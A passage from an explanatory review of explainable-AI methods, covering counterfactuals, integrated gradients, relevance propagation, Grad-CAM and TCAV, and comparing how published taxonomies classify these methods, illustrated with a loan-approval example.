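where x is the actual case, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. In practice a program solves for x′, raises λ so that a miss costs more, and repeats this until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points can produce several different answers, which together give the applicant a choice.

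For the loan, a search by hand is enough. Three applicants differ from (1,0,0) in a single feature. Losing the high income gives 0.2, lowering the debt gives 0.6, and clearing the late payments gives 0.7. Only the last passes, so the explanation is that the applicant would have been approved with a clean payment record and everything else unchanged. A clean record is necessary, because all three kinds of applicant that the lender approves have one. An applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt first or wait for the record to improve can therefore see that a better record would be enough for approval, while paying off the debt alone would not.

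Lowering the debt would bring this applicant's score to 0.6, but the Shapley values could have misled them into expecting 0.7 and a loan, because heavy debt got −0.2 in the comparison with the ideal applicant. The −0.2 is an average over two situations, one with a clean record and one with late payments, and the applicant is in only one of them. Shapley values divide up the gap between two scores, so an applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual instead. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe the same confusion inside organisations, where engineers give a ranked list of influential variables to people who want to know how the prediction would change under an intervention they could make.

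Counterfactuals depend on a choice too, namely the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search altered one student's grade average to −1.6 and another's to 8.4. Grade averages have a much narrower range than exam scores, so changing them looked cheap. The authors' preferred distance divides each change by how much the feature typically varies:

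d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the middle value. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. With this distance, the grade averages stayed the same. One student would have needed an exam score of 34 instead of 39. For the two black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual changed the exam score and also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

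The method uses no causal model. It holds every other feature fixed, although in practice changing one feature may change others. If the lender also scored time in the current job, an applicant who changed jobs for a higher salary would score better on income but worse on time in the job. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to lay people. They are more cautious about images, where the search tends to find tiny pixel changes that alter the output but don't correspond to any realistic picture.

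### Examples and prototypes

An explanation can also consist of other cases. The lender could show the applicant the most similar person who got a loan, (1,0,1). This gives the same information as the counterfactual, but the person exists in the records. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which examples worked well for both experts and non-experts. However, examples leave the reader to work out which similarities matter. The applicant is as close to (0,0,0), who was refused, as to (1,0,1), who was approved.

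A *prototype* is a case that represents a whole group. One simple way to choose it is to take the member with the smallest total distance to all the others. If the lender's records hold one applicant of each kind, the prototype of the five refused applicants is (0,0,0), and the prototype of the three approved ones is (1,1,1). These are the two references from the Shapley calculation. Using (1,1,1) explains why the applicant fell short of a typical approved applicant, while using (0,0,0) explains how the applicant differs from a typical refused one. A refused applicant is more likely to want the comparison with a typical approved applicant.

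Prototypes can also help a builder review a model as a whole. SP-LIME, a companion to LIME by Ribeiro and colleagues, selects a small set of representative cases and shows their explanations with as little repetition as possible. *Influence functions* instead estimate, without retraining the model, how much a prediction would change if one training case had been left out. For the lender, this could reveal that a refusal depended on a few badly recorded old loans, which no list of features would show.

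### Gradients

A photograph has far too many pixels to test one at a time. A single computation of a neural network's gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, so the earliest heatmaps for images displayed the gradient. But *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. In its example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, if a lender gave more points for income only up to a certain salary, the gradient for income would be zero for an applicant who earned more than that, even though income had raised their score.

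Their solution, *integrated gradients*, starts from a reference x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, averaging the gradient along the way:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) · ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

In the example, with 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. The amounts for all features add up to the difference between F(x) and F(x′). A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. They recommend checking that the amounts add up as they should and using more points if they don't.

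Along the path from (1,1,1) to the refused applicant, the gradient for low debt is 0.1 + 0.2c. Since c falls steadily from 1 to 0, this gradient averages 0.2. The gradient for a clean record is 0.2 + 0.2b, which averages 0.3. Each feature changes by −1, so low debt contributes −0.2 and a clean record contributes −0.3, the same as their Shapley values. The calculation passes through points where low debt is only half true, which the formula can score but no real applicant can match.

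Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is 0 for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point between the reference and the actual inputs. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to meet certain conditions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four replacement results, each from a different set of conditions.

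For images, the usual reference is a completely black picture, because it contains no objects. Under the formula, a pixel that is black in the actual image has x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub> = 0, so it gets no credit, however much it matters. If a network recognises a black cat by its fur, the explanation will omit the blackest parts of the fur.

Integrated gradients have still helped to find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, and saw that several atoms had identical attribution scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the network's design. They also found that the name "Charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question in a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they need.

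### Relevance propagation and class activation maps

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

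R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> ( z<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>kj</sub> ) · R<sub>j</sub>

Here z<sub>ij</sub> is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, down to the pixels or words. There, positive relevance counts for the decision and negative relevance counts against it. When the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, the fraction becomes very large. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies the method to tissue images, adds a constant to the denominator to prevent this.

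Lundberg and Lee note that the rule is equivalent to a related method, DeepLIFT, with the reference value of every unit set to zero. The rule therefore has an implicit reference, which the user cannot choose.

Passing relevance back layer by layer also makes the explanation depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and relevance propagation explained them differently. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this happens with a version of SHAP that also works layer by layer. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1 and with a reference value of 0. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then the third, the inputs are credited with 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, they are credited with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Shapley values for the model as a whole are 1/3 each. This dependence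 on the network's structure is a serious defect for an applicant, who is affected only by the output, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to know how this particular network computes it.

*Class activation maps* are specific to convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers. Such a network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs in the image. The original method multiplies each map by its weight in the score for a class, such as "dog", and adds the results into a heatmap. It works only if the network averages each map to a single number and feeds these numbers straight into the final score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) removes this restriction by taking the weights from gradients:

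heatmap = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sub>k</sub>)

A<sub>k</sub> is the k-th feature map, and α<sub>k</sub> is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over the map's cells. The program then stretches the resulting heatmap to the size of the image. The heatmap is coarse because the last feature maps may have only 14 by 14 cells. It also omits evidence against the class, since the formula replaces negative values with zero.

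### Concepts

A heatmap shows which pixels in an image are important, but people still have to guess what about them matters. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with written captions and showed 50 people the resulting heatmaps. The participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

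Kim and colleagues propose testing directly whether a *concept*, such as stripes, affects a model's answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of checking whether the concept "woman" affects a network that recognises doctors in photographs. No single pixel represents that concept, and it need not be labelled in the training data.

The method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activity of the units in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of recordings, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, v, represents "more striped". For each zebra picture x, the method calculates how the zebra score h would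 change if the layer's activity f<sub>l</sub>(x) moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f<sub>l</sub>(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score describes the whole class rather than one picture, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the model's zebra score for every picture by a tiny amount would get the maximum of 1.

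Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. A concept that passes this test may still not match its name. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEO pictures contained suits and ties. The method also won't reveal an important concept that nobody thinks to test.

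Experts can supply concepts in fields where they already have names for what they look for. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 on scans of the retina. For the most severe grade, the concepts doctors use had high scores. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the importance the network gave these aneurysms at grade 1.

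## How do the major taxonomies divide the field?

The eleven papers in Speith's review classify explanation methods in different ways. One sorts them mainly by how they work, which might put LIME with counterfactual search because both try altered versions of an input. Another sorts them mainly by what they produce, which might put LIME with Shapley values because both give each feature a score. Five describe each method along several independent dimensions, and the other four mix different sorting principles. Speith also suggests which readers each approach suits, based on the content of the categories rather than tests with readers.

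### By how a method works

Speith's main example of this approach is a 2019 paper by Samek and Müller, which has three categories based on how a method gets information out of a model:

- *Local perturbation* changes the input slightly and records how the output responds.
- *Leveraging structure* uses properties of the model itself, such as a neural network's gradients or the layers through which relevance propagation passes its scores.
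- *Meta-explanation* takes explanations from other methods as its raw material. One method that Schwalbe and Finzel describe, Spectral Relevance Analysis, fits here. It sorts the heatmaps of many images into clusters to find patterns in the model's overall behaviour.

Samek and Müller also list surrogates, but Speith leaves them out here because a surrogate is what a method produces rather than how it works. Speith adds two categories from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, example extraction and *architecture modification*. The original class activation maps are an example of architecture modification because they need a layer that averages each feature map.

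For the refused applicant, a perturbation method lowers the debt and compares the scores, while a method that leverages structure calculates the gradient for low debt. Both give 0.1, but only the gradient requires access to the formula.

Speith thinks classifying methods by their working principles is most useful to people who want to develop new methods, because it shows them which principles already exist. It is less useful for choosing a method, since the same principle can lead to different kinds of explanation. Perturbation, for example, can produce a heatmap or a surrogate model.

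### By what a method produces

Speith's example of the result-based approach is a 2021 paper by McDermid and colleagues, which has three categories: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. For the refused applicant, these could be the list of Shapley values, the tree of three questions, and the approved applicant (1,0,1).

This approach suits people choosing a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation its users need. Speith adds that many people can quickly understand examples and feature scores, while surrogates are for readers with a solid background in machine learning. That seems too general, since most loan applicants could follow the three-question tree, which is a surrogate, while a list of Shapley values misleads anyone who doesn't know the reference.

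A builder who has chosen feature importance also needs to know what access a method requires. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but integrated gradients needs the network's gradients. A taxonomy that sorts methods by only one criterion cannot show both the kind of explanation a method produces and the access it requires.

### By independent dimensions

The approach that Speith calls *conceptual* classifies a method along several separate dimensions. The three core dimensions, which most authors share, are whether a method is transparent or post-hoc, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific. LIME, for example, is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, while TCAV is post-hoc, global and model-specific. The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific matters only for post-hoc methods, so there are six possible combinations.

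Authors can add a dimension without rearranging the others, so Speith recommends this approach for an overview of the whole field and a starting point for interdisciplinary work. But the number of combinations grows quickly, since adding a dimension with five values turns six combinations into thirty. The core dimensions are also technical, while a psychologist may care more about how an explanation helps people understand.

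#### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, start with the problem to be solved. They count a method as "opening the black box" if it solves any of four problems:

- *Model explanation* means making the logic of the whole model understandable, for example with a global surrogate.
- *Outcome explanation* means giving the reasons for one output.
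- *Model inspection* means producing a representation, usually a visual one, of how the model works. A *partial dependence plot*, for instance, shows the model's average output for each value of one feature. If all eight possible loan applicants had heavy debts, their average score would be 0.45, and if they all had low debt it would be 0.65.
- *Transparent box design* means training a model that people can understand as it stands.

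They also define the problems formally. In transparent box design, the starting point is a dataset D = {X, Y} of inputs and known outcomes. The task is to find a learning procedure L<sub>c</sub> such that

L<sub>c</sub>(D) = c

where c is a comprehensible predictor. This implies that some function, local or global, can take c and return an explanation that a person understands. For the lender, D is the file of past loans and c could be a points sheet. The definition does not settle when a predictor is comprehensible, so a builder still needs a criterion such as simulatability.

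*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* is meant for researchers who already have a problem definition, a type of black box and a desired explanation, according to its abstract, so it also sorts methods by type of explanation, model and data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) arranges the four problems as a hierarchy. It separates explanation by design from black-box explanation, then divides black-box explanation into model explanation, outcome explanation and inspection. It also reorganises the taxonomy by type of data, which is convenient for builders because they know whether their data are tables, images or text even if they don't know which of the four problems they have.

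#### Processing and representation

Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, divide explanations of deep networks by what they explain. An explanation of *processing* describes why a particular input leads to a particular output, and an explanation of *representation* describes what information the network contains. They compare the first to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of the steps it ran, and the second to explaining the program's internal data structures. A heatmap for one photograph explains processing, while the direction that TCAV finds for "more striped" concerns representation.

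The remaining category in Gilpin and colleagues' taxonomy is *explanation-producing systems*, networks whose architecture makes their own behaviour easier to interpret. Schwalbe and Finzel take three standard outputs of such systems from that taxonomy. An attention map highlights the parts of an input that mattered. In a *disentangled representation*, single units or groups of units stand for concepts that people can name. The third output is an explanation in words, sometimes combined with pictures.

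#### A tree of questions

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) present a taxonomy together with AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source toolkit with eight explanation methods and two evaluation metrics. The taxonomy is a tree of questions that developers might ask when looking for a method. Speith notes that no question appears in it more than once.

The toolkit covers explanations of data, transparent models, and both local and global post-hoc explanations. A developer at the lender would reach different methods for finding odd patterns in the loan records, replacing the model with a readable one, or explaining a single refusal. A tree is easier to use than a set of dimensions because the developer answers one question at a time. But it fixes the order of the questions, which is inconvenient for someone who can answer a later question but not an earlier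 one.

#### Output formats

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sorted about 350 papers into four clusters: reviews, work on the notion of explainability, new methods, and evaluations of methods. They found the papers by searching Google Scholar and then following bibliographies until no new articles turned up. The top level of their taxonomy classifies the literature instead of the methods, so it is more useful to researchers looking for papers than to builders choosing a tool.

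Vilone and Longo's more distinctive contribution is to classify methods by output format, which can be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. They later devoted a separate article to this, *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*. The same result, in McDermid and colleagues' sense, can appear in different formats. The lender could show the amounts for debt and late payments, −0.2 and −0.3, as numbers, as bars on a chart or in a sentence, and all three would still be feature importance. Speith reports that Vilone and Longo consider numbers better suited to experts than to laypeople. Speith also points out that text takes time to read, which is a problem when someone has to decide quickly.

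#### Fact sheets

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, go furthest in adding dimensions. They propose that every explanation method should come with a completed form of 36 items in five groups:

- *Functional* (9 items): what the method can be used on. This covers the type of learning problem, whether the method explains data, a model or a prediction, its scope, its computing cost, the models and features it can handle, and its assumptions.
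- *Operational* (10 items): how people use the method. Examples are the medium, the intended audience, whether users can interact with it, and whether they may read the explanation causally.
- *Usability* (11 items): what the person receiving the explanation needs. An explanation should be true to the model, for instance, and it should be brief, fit what the person already knows and suggest something to do.
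- *Safety* (4 items): what the explanation reveals about the model and its data, how people could misuse it, how stable it is, and how good it is where the model itself is unsure.
- *Validation* (2 items): user studies and synthetic experiments.

Some of the usability items cover things the broader taxonomies leave out. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant already has three others, and paying back any one of them would be enough for approval. The three counterfactuals are equally correct, but Sokol and Flach say that people find the most recent loan the most natural reason, a preference they list as *chronology*.

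The same list can serve as a fact sheet for an existing method or as a work sheet for someone designing a new one. Sokol and Flach include a completed sheet for LIME. They advise authors to state whether each entry describes the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation, because an implementation may lack properties that the algorithm has in theory.

Speith objects that more than 30 dimensions are too many to give an overview, and describes the sheets as a list of attributes more than a taxonomy. The criticism is fair for readers new to the field. But the detail is useful to a team deciding between two or three candidate methods, which can use the functional items as a checklist for ruling out unsuitable methods.

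#### A merger of more than 50 surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel wanted a taxonomy that fully covered earlier work. They considered most existing ones shallow, limited to one sub-field, or merely a way to arrange the chapters of a survey. They collected terms from the surveys, identified synonyms, and arranged the result in the order someone would follow to build an explanation system.

The *problem definition* comes first. It covers the task (such as classification or regression), the type of input data, and how understandable the model is. A model can be transparent, *blended* (with transparent parts inside an opaque whole), or *self-explaining* (it outputs an explanation along with each prediction). Otherwise it needs a post-hoc method.

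The next part describes the *explanator*, the component that produces the explanations. Its main aspects are

- the input it needs, including access to the model and whether it covers one case or all of them
- the object it explains, which can be the model's processing, its inner representation, its development during training, its uncertainty or the data
- the type of output, such as examples, counterfactuals, prototypes, feature importance or rules
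- how users can interact with it
- any formal constraints it has to meet.

This part is more detailed than most other taxonomies. For example, it has a *hybrid* level between model-agnostic and model-specific, for methods that need part of a model's internal output but not its full architecture. One such method is DeepRED, which extracts rules from a neural network by working backwards through the outputs of its layers and fitting decision trees between them.

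The last part contains metrics for judging the explanations, which Schwalbe and Finzel divide by how much human judgement they require.

The lender could use the scheme to write a specification. The task is classification, the data are tabular, and the model is opaque to the applicant. The explanator may use only inputs and outputs, must explain single cases, and should produce counterfactuals. The scheme also makes it easier to notice that methods for classifiers often need the continuous score behind a decision. If an outside supplier ran the model and returned only "approved" or "refused", lowering the applicant's debt would seem to have no effect, even though it raises the score.

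Schwalbe and Finzel intend their taxonomy for beginners, practitioners and researchers, but it has so many branches that it probably serves beginners least well.

### By a mixture of principles

The upper levels of a mixed taxonomy separate transparent models from post-hoc explanations, and model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones. The lowest level mixes different kinds of categories. In the four papers Speith reviewed, these categories are roughly simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith recommends such taxonomies to newcomers because they combine the most important distinctions and cover many methods, but warns that the lowest-level categories overlap.

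Barredo Arrieta and colleagues produced the most detailed of these, arranging about 400 contributions into two taxonomies. Their general taxonomy first separates transparent models from post-hoc explanations. It then divides the post-hoc methods into those that work for any model and those made for a particular kind of model, and subdivides each group into up to six types of explanation. The table shows what each type could look like for the loan.

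| Type | What it provides | Example for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or symbols that describe how the model works or why it gave a result | "We refused the loan because of late payments" |
| Visual | A picture of the model's behaviour | A chart of the average score for heavy and low debt |
| Local | An explanation of one part of the range of possible inputs | Among applicants with high incomes, a clean payment record decides |
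| By example | Cases that show what the model has learned | The approved applicant (1,0,1) |
| By simplification | A simpler model built to resemble the original | The tree of three questions |
| Feature relevance | A score for each feature | −0.2 for debt and −0.3 for late payments |

Builders can use this taxonomy to find literature on the kind of model they have. For tree ensembles, researchers had mostly used simplification and feature relevance. For *support vector machines*, which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases, they had usually used simplification and local explanations. For convolutional networks, they had mainly used feature relevance and visual explanations. For *recurrent networks*, which process sequences such as sentences one step at a time, they had mainly used feature relevance.

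These entries record what researchers had tried by 2019 and don't rank the methods by how well they work. For example, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found no work after 2017 on explaining support vector machines. They suggest that researchers had moved on to deep learning or that these models were already well understood, and neither reason would make the older methods worse.

Their other taxonomy covers only deep learning and extends the one by Gilpin and colleagues, so its first categories are processing, representation and explanation-producing systems. This changes which methods appear together. The deep learning taxonomy puts two relevance methods under heatmaps because both show which parts of an input mattered, while the general taxonomy separates them because one is for convolutional networks and the other for recurrent networks. The deep learning taxonomy also splits up two methods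 that the general one lists together as simplifications of multi-layer networks, placing one under processing and the other under representation.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think the deep learning taxonomy is useful for debugging. A programmer can examine either the steps a program took or the data it stored, depending on the fault. Similarly, an engineer who finds that a network mislabels one photograph could start with methods that explain the network's processing. If the engineer suspects that the network never learned to tell two animals apart, they could start with methods that explain its representation.

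### Starting from the audience

All of these taxonomies begin with the method, the model or the technical problem. Speith describes an alternative by Langer and colleagues that begins with the people who need the explanation and links technical dimensions to their needs. Someone affected by a decision is likely to want a local explanation, to find out whether that decision was discriminatory. A regulator is more interested in discrimination across many decisions, and a developer may prefer model-specific methods that expose the model's internals.

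*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design process with three questions: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. It distinguishes four groups of people by their knowledge and goals. Job titles are not enough, because a researcher and an engineer may share the goal of understanding a model better. For the "what" question, the paper classifies methods by their scope, the access to the model they require and the resources they need. It also separates *behavioural* methods, which relate inputs to outputs, from *mechanistic* ones, which examine a model's internal workings.

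| Group | Knowledge of the subject / of the technology | Goal | Methods that Dhar and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as engineers | Low / high | Debug and improve the model | Gradient-based attribution, surrogates, mechanistic methods |
| Operators, such as doctors and bankers | High / low | Use outputs in their own decisions | Counterfactuals |
| Validators, such as auditors | Medium / medium | Check fairness, robustness and compliance | Gradient-based attribution, surrogates, counterfactuals, tests of what information a network holds |
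| Subjects, such as patients and customers | Low / low | Understand or contest a decision | Counterfactuals |

The suggestion for subjects fits the loan example, in which a counterfactual showed the applicant what to change and the Shapley values did not. The suggestion for operators is less convincing, because a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model may want to know how heavily each fact counted as well as what would have reversed the result. Dhar and colleagues support the process with earlier literature and an imagined case, so these matches are starting points for a design. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that one person can belong to several groups, as when a developer audits a model.

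### Narrower and wider taxonomies in 2025 and 2026

Some recent taxonomies cover much less than the whole field, which allows them to be more exact. Sarpong and Commey deal only with methods that divide one output among the input features. They leave out counterfactuals, examples and transparent models, and touch on concepts only at the boundary. Instead of sorting methods by name, they identify five mathematical choices that define an attribution:

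- The *value function* determines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The *reference* determines what the method compares the case with.
- The *path* determines the route from the reference to the case, such as the straight line in integrated gradients.
- The *perturbation distribution* determines which altered inputs count as near the case, as the width σ does in LIME.
- The *conservation rule* determines what quantity a method passes back through a network, as in relevance propagation.

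This scheme can distinguish two uses of the same method, such as Shapley values computed for the refused applicant against two different references. Every taxonomy so far would put both explanations under the same entry, although they differ in one of the five choices. The scheme also shows similarities between methods with different names. For instance, one version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the steps between inputs become small.

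Sarpong and Commey then compare the methods by the conditions they satisfy, such as whether the amounts add up and whether two models that always give the same outputs get the same explanation. They argue that when two attributions disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because choosing between them means choosing between sets of conditions. This applies only if both attributions are computed correctly. An integrated gradient calculated with too few points, for example, is wrong. They also give researchers who use attributions a ten-item checklist of assumptions to report.

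A taxonomy can also be narrow because it covers one field of application. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 100 studies of AI systems that analyse digitised tissue slides. It uses the three familiar axes but adds a level of scope for a region or a whole slide, between the single case and the whole model. It then describes five families of methods, based on backpropagation, perturbation, features, concepts and examples. This is a mixture in Speith's sense, since the first two names refer to how methods work and the others mostly to the form of the explanation.

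For each family of methods, Innani and colleagues give practical information that a general taxonomy lacks, including how much computing the methods need, what validation they require and how ready they are for clinical use. They note, for example, that perturbation methods work even on a supplier's closed model. But covering part of a slide with a solid colour creates something that isn't tissue, which distorts the explanation, and some of these methods have to run the model thousands of times per slide. Innani and colleagues match methods to five clinical questions instead of recommending one method for everything.

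They also define seven terms for pathology, including two for properties that people easily confuse. *Causal validity* means that a highlighted region influences the prediction, so covering it changes the result. *Causability* means that the explanation helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding. If a network relies on the edge of the slide, a heatmap that highlights the edge has causal validity but low causability. Their definition of interpretability is unusual in that it counts a complex model as interpretable if a pathologist can directly check its output, such as an outline of each cell nucleus. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would still call such a model opaque.

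Paterakis and colleagues, by contrast, argue that most taxonomies are too narrow because they concentrate on a model's output. Their *Holistic XAI* follows the stages of the work and has six components: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel that communicates the explanations. It matches these to three groups of users (domain experts, data analysts and data scientists) and includes 112 questions they might ask. A loan officer, for instance, might want to know whether the payment records are reliable, which no explanation of a single score can answer. An AI agent built on a language model chooses among explanation tools and puts the results into words for each user.

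Arya and colleagues, Sokol and Flach, and Schwalbe and Finzel already cover explanations of data. The larger change is to treat the choices made while setting up and training a model as things to explain too. A team can check for gaps by going through the question bank and marking the questions its tools cannot answer.

The table below lists the main question each taxonomy begins with. A reader who cannot yet answer that question will find the taxonomy hard to use, however good its categories are. Speith suggested the intended users in the first two rows.

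| Taxonomy | First dividing question | Categories | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and Müller | How does the method get its information? | Perturbation, structure, meta-explanation, surrogates | Developers of new methods |
| McDermid and colleagues | What does the method produce? | Feature importance, surrogates, examples | People choosing a method for an application |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Which problem needs solving? | Model explanation, outcome explanation, inspection, transparent design | Researchers who know their model type and the explanation they want |
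| Gilpin and colleagues | What about the network needs explaining? | Processing, representation, explanation-producing systems | Researchers working on deep networks |
| Arya and colleagues | What kind of explanation does the developer need? | Data, transparent models, local and global post-hoc explanations | Developers and others who need explanations |
| Vilone and Longo | What is the paper about? | Reviews, notions, methods, evaluation; five output formats | Researchers, and people choosing a format |
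| Sokol and Flach | None; the user fills in all 36 items | Functional, operational, usability, safety, validation | Researchers and practitioners comparing or designing methods |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Which step of building an explanation system is it? | Problem definition, explanator, metrics | Beginners, practitioners and researchers |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, general | Is the model transparent? | Transparent models; six post-hoc types | Newcomers and professionals from other fields |
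| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, deep learning | What about the network needs explaining? | Processing, representation, explanation-producing systems | People studying or debugging deep networks |
| Dhar and colleagues | Who needs the explanation? | Developers, operators, validators, subjects | Practitioners designing explanations |
| Sarpong and Commey | Which mathematical choices define the attribution? | Value function, reference, path, perturbation distribution, conservation rule | Authors of studies that use attributions |
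| Innani and colleagues | Is the explanation part of the model or added later? | Three axes, five method families | Researchers, clinicians and regulators in pathology |
| Paterakis and colleagues | Which part of the workflow needs explaining? | Data, set-up, learning, output, quality, communication | Domain experts, data analysts and data scientists |

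## Why do taxonomies place the same method in different categories?

A developer who looks up LIME in several taxonomies may find it under "surrogate model", "simplification" or "feature importance". Speith compared where five taxonomies put seven popular methods. The taxonomies are by Angelov and colleagues; Vilone and Longo; Belle and Papantonis (*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*); McDermid, Jia and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence explainability*, 2021); and Samek and Müller (*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The table gives Speith's entries, with a dash where there is none. The entry for DeepLIFT under McDermid and colleagues is doubtful, as explained below.

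| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local | Example-based | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
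| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed |
| Relevance propagation | Pixel-based | – | – | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | – | Numerical |
| TCAV | Concept models | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |

The last column lists output formats, which Speith included to show that a method's format doesn't follow from how it works or what it produces. In the other four columns, SHAP is the only method whose entries all mean the same thing.

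### LIME: two names and two true descriptions

"Simplification" and "surrogate" are two names for one category. Speith finds "simplification" misleading because it could also mean changing the original model, as architecture modification does. Readers can easily guess that "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are also near-synonyms.

LIME can correctly be classed under either "surrogate" or "feature importance", but the choice is more than a matter of wording. Its small linear model is a surrogate, and the weights that the user sees are feature scores. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) classes LIME as a local surrogate, and *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) still tests it as one, by measuring how closely it agrees with the model it imitates. McDermid and colleagues describe the same surrogate but classify LIME by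 its scores.

A surrogate doesn't have to produce scores. The 2020 survey also describes LORE, which fits a local surrogate and extracts decision rules and counterfactual rules from it. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) proposes a surrogate framework meant to support any format of explanation. "Surrogate" and "feature importance" therefore describe different aspects of a method, and a taxonomy that treats them as alternatives omits one true description of any method that fits both.

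### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT: one name for different things

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both explain a neural network's output by comparing the input with a reference input. Speith reports that McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based but not integrated gradients, while Samek and Müller do the reverse.

Only half of this contrast is in the papers themselves. McDermid and colleagues describe DeepLIFT among gradient-based methods, directly after integrated gradients, which they say it approximates well in most situations. Speith's entry is therefore probably a mistake.

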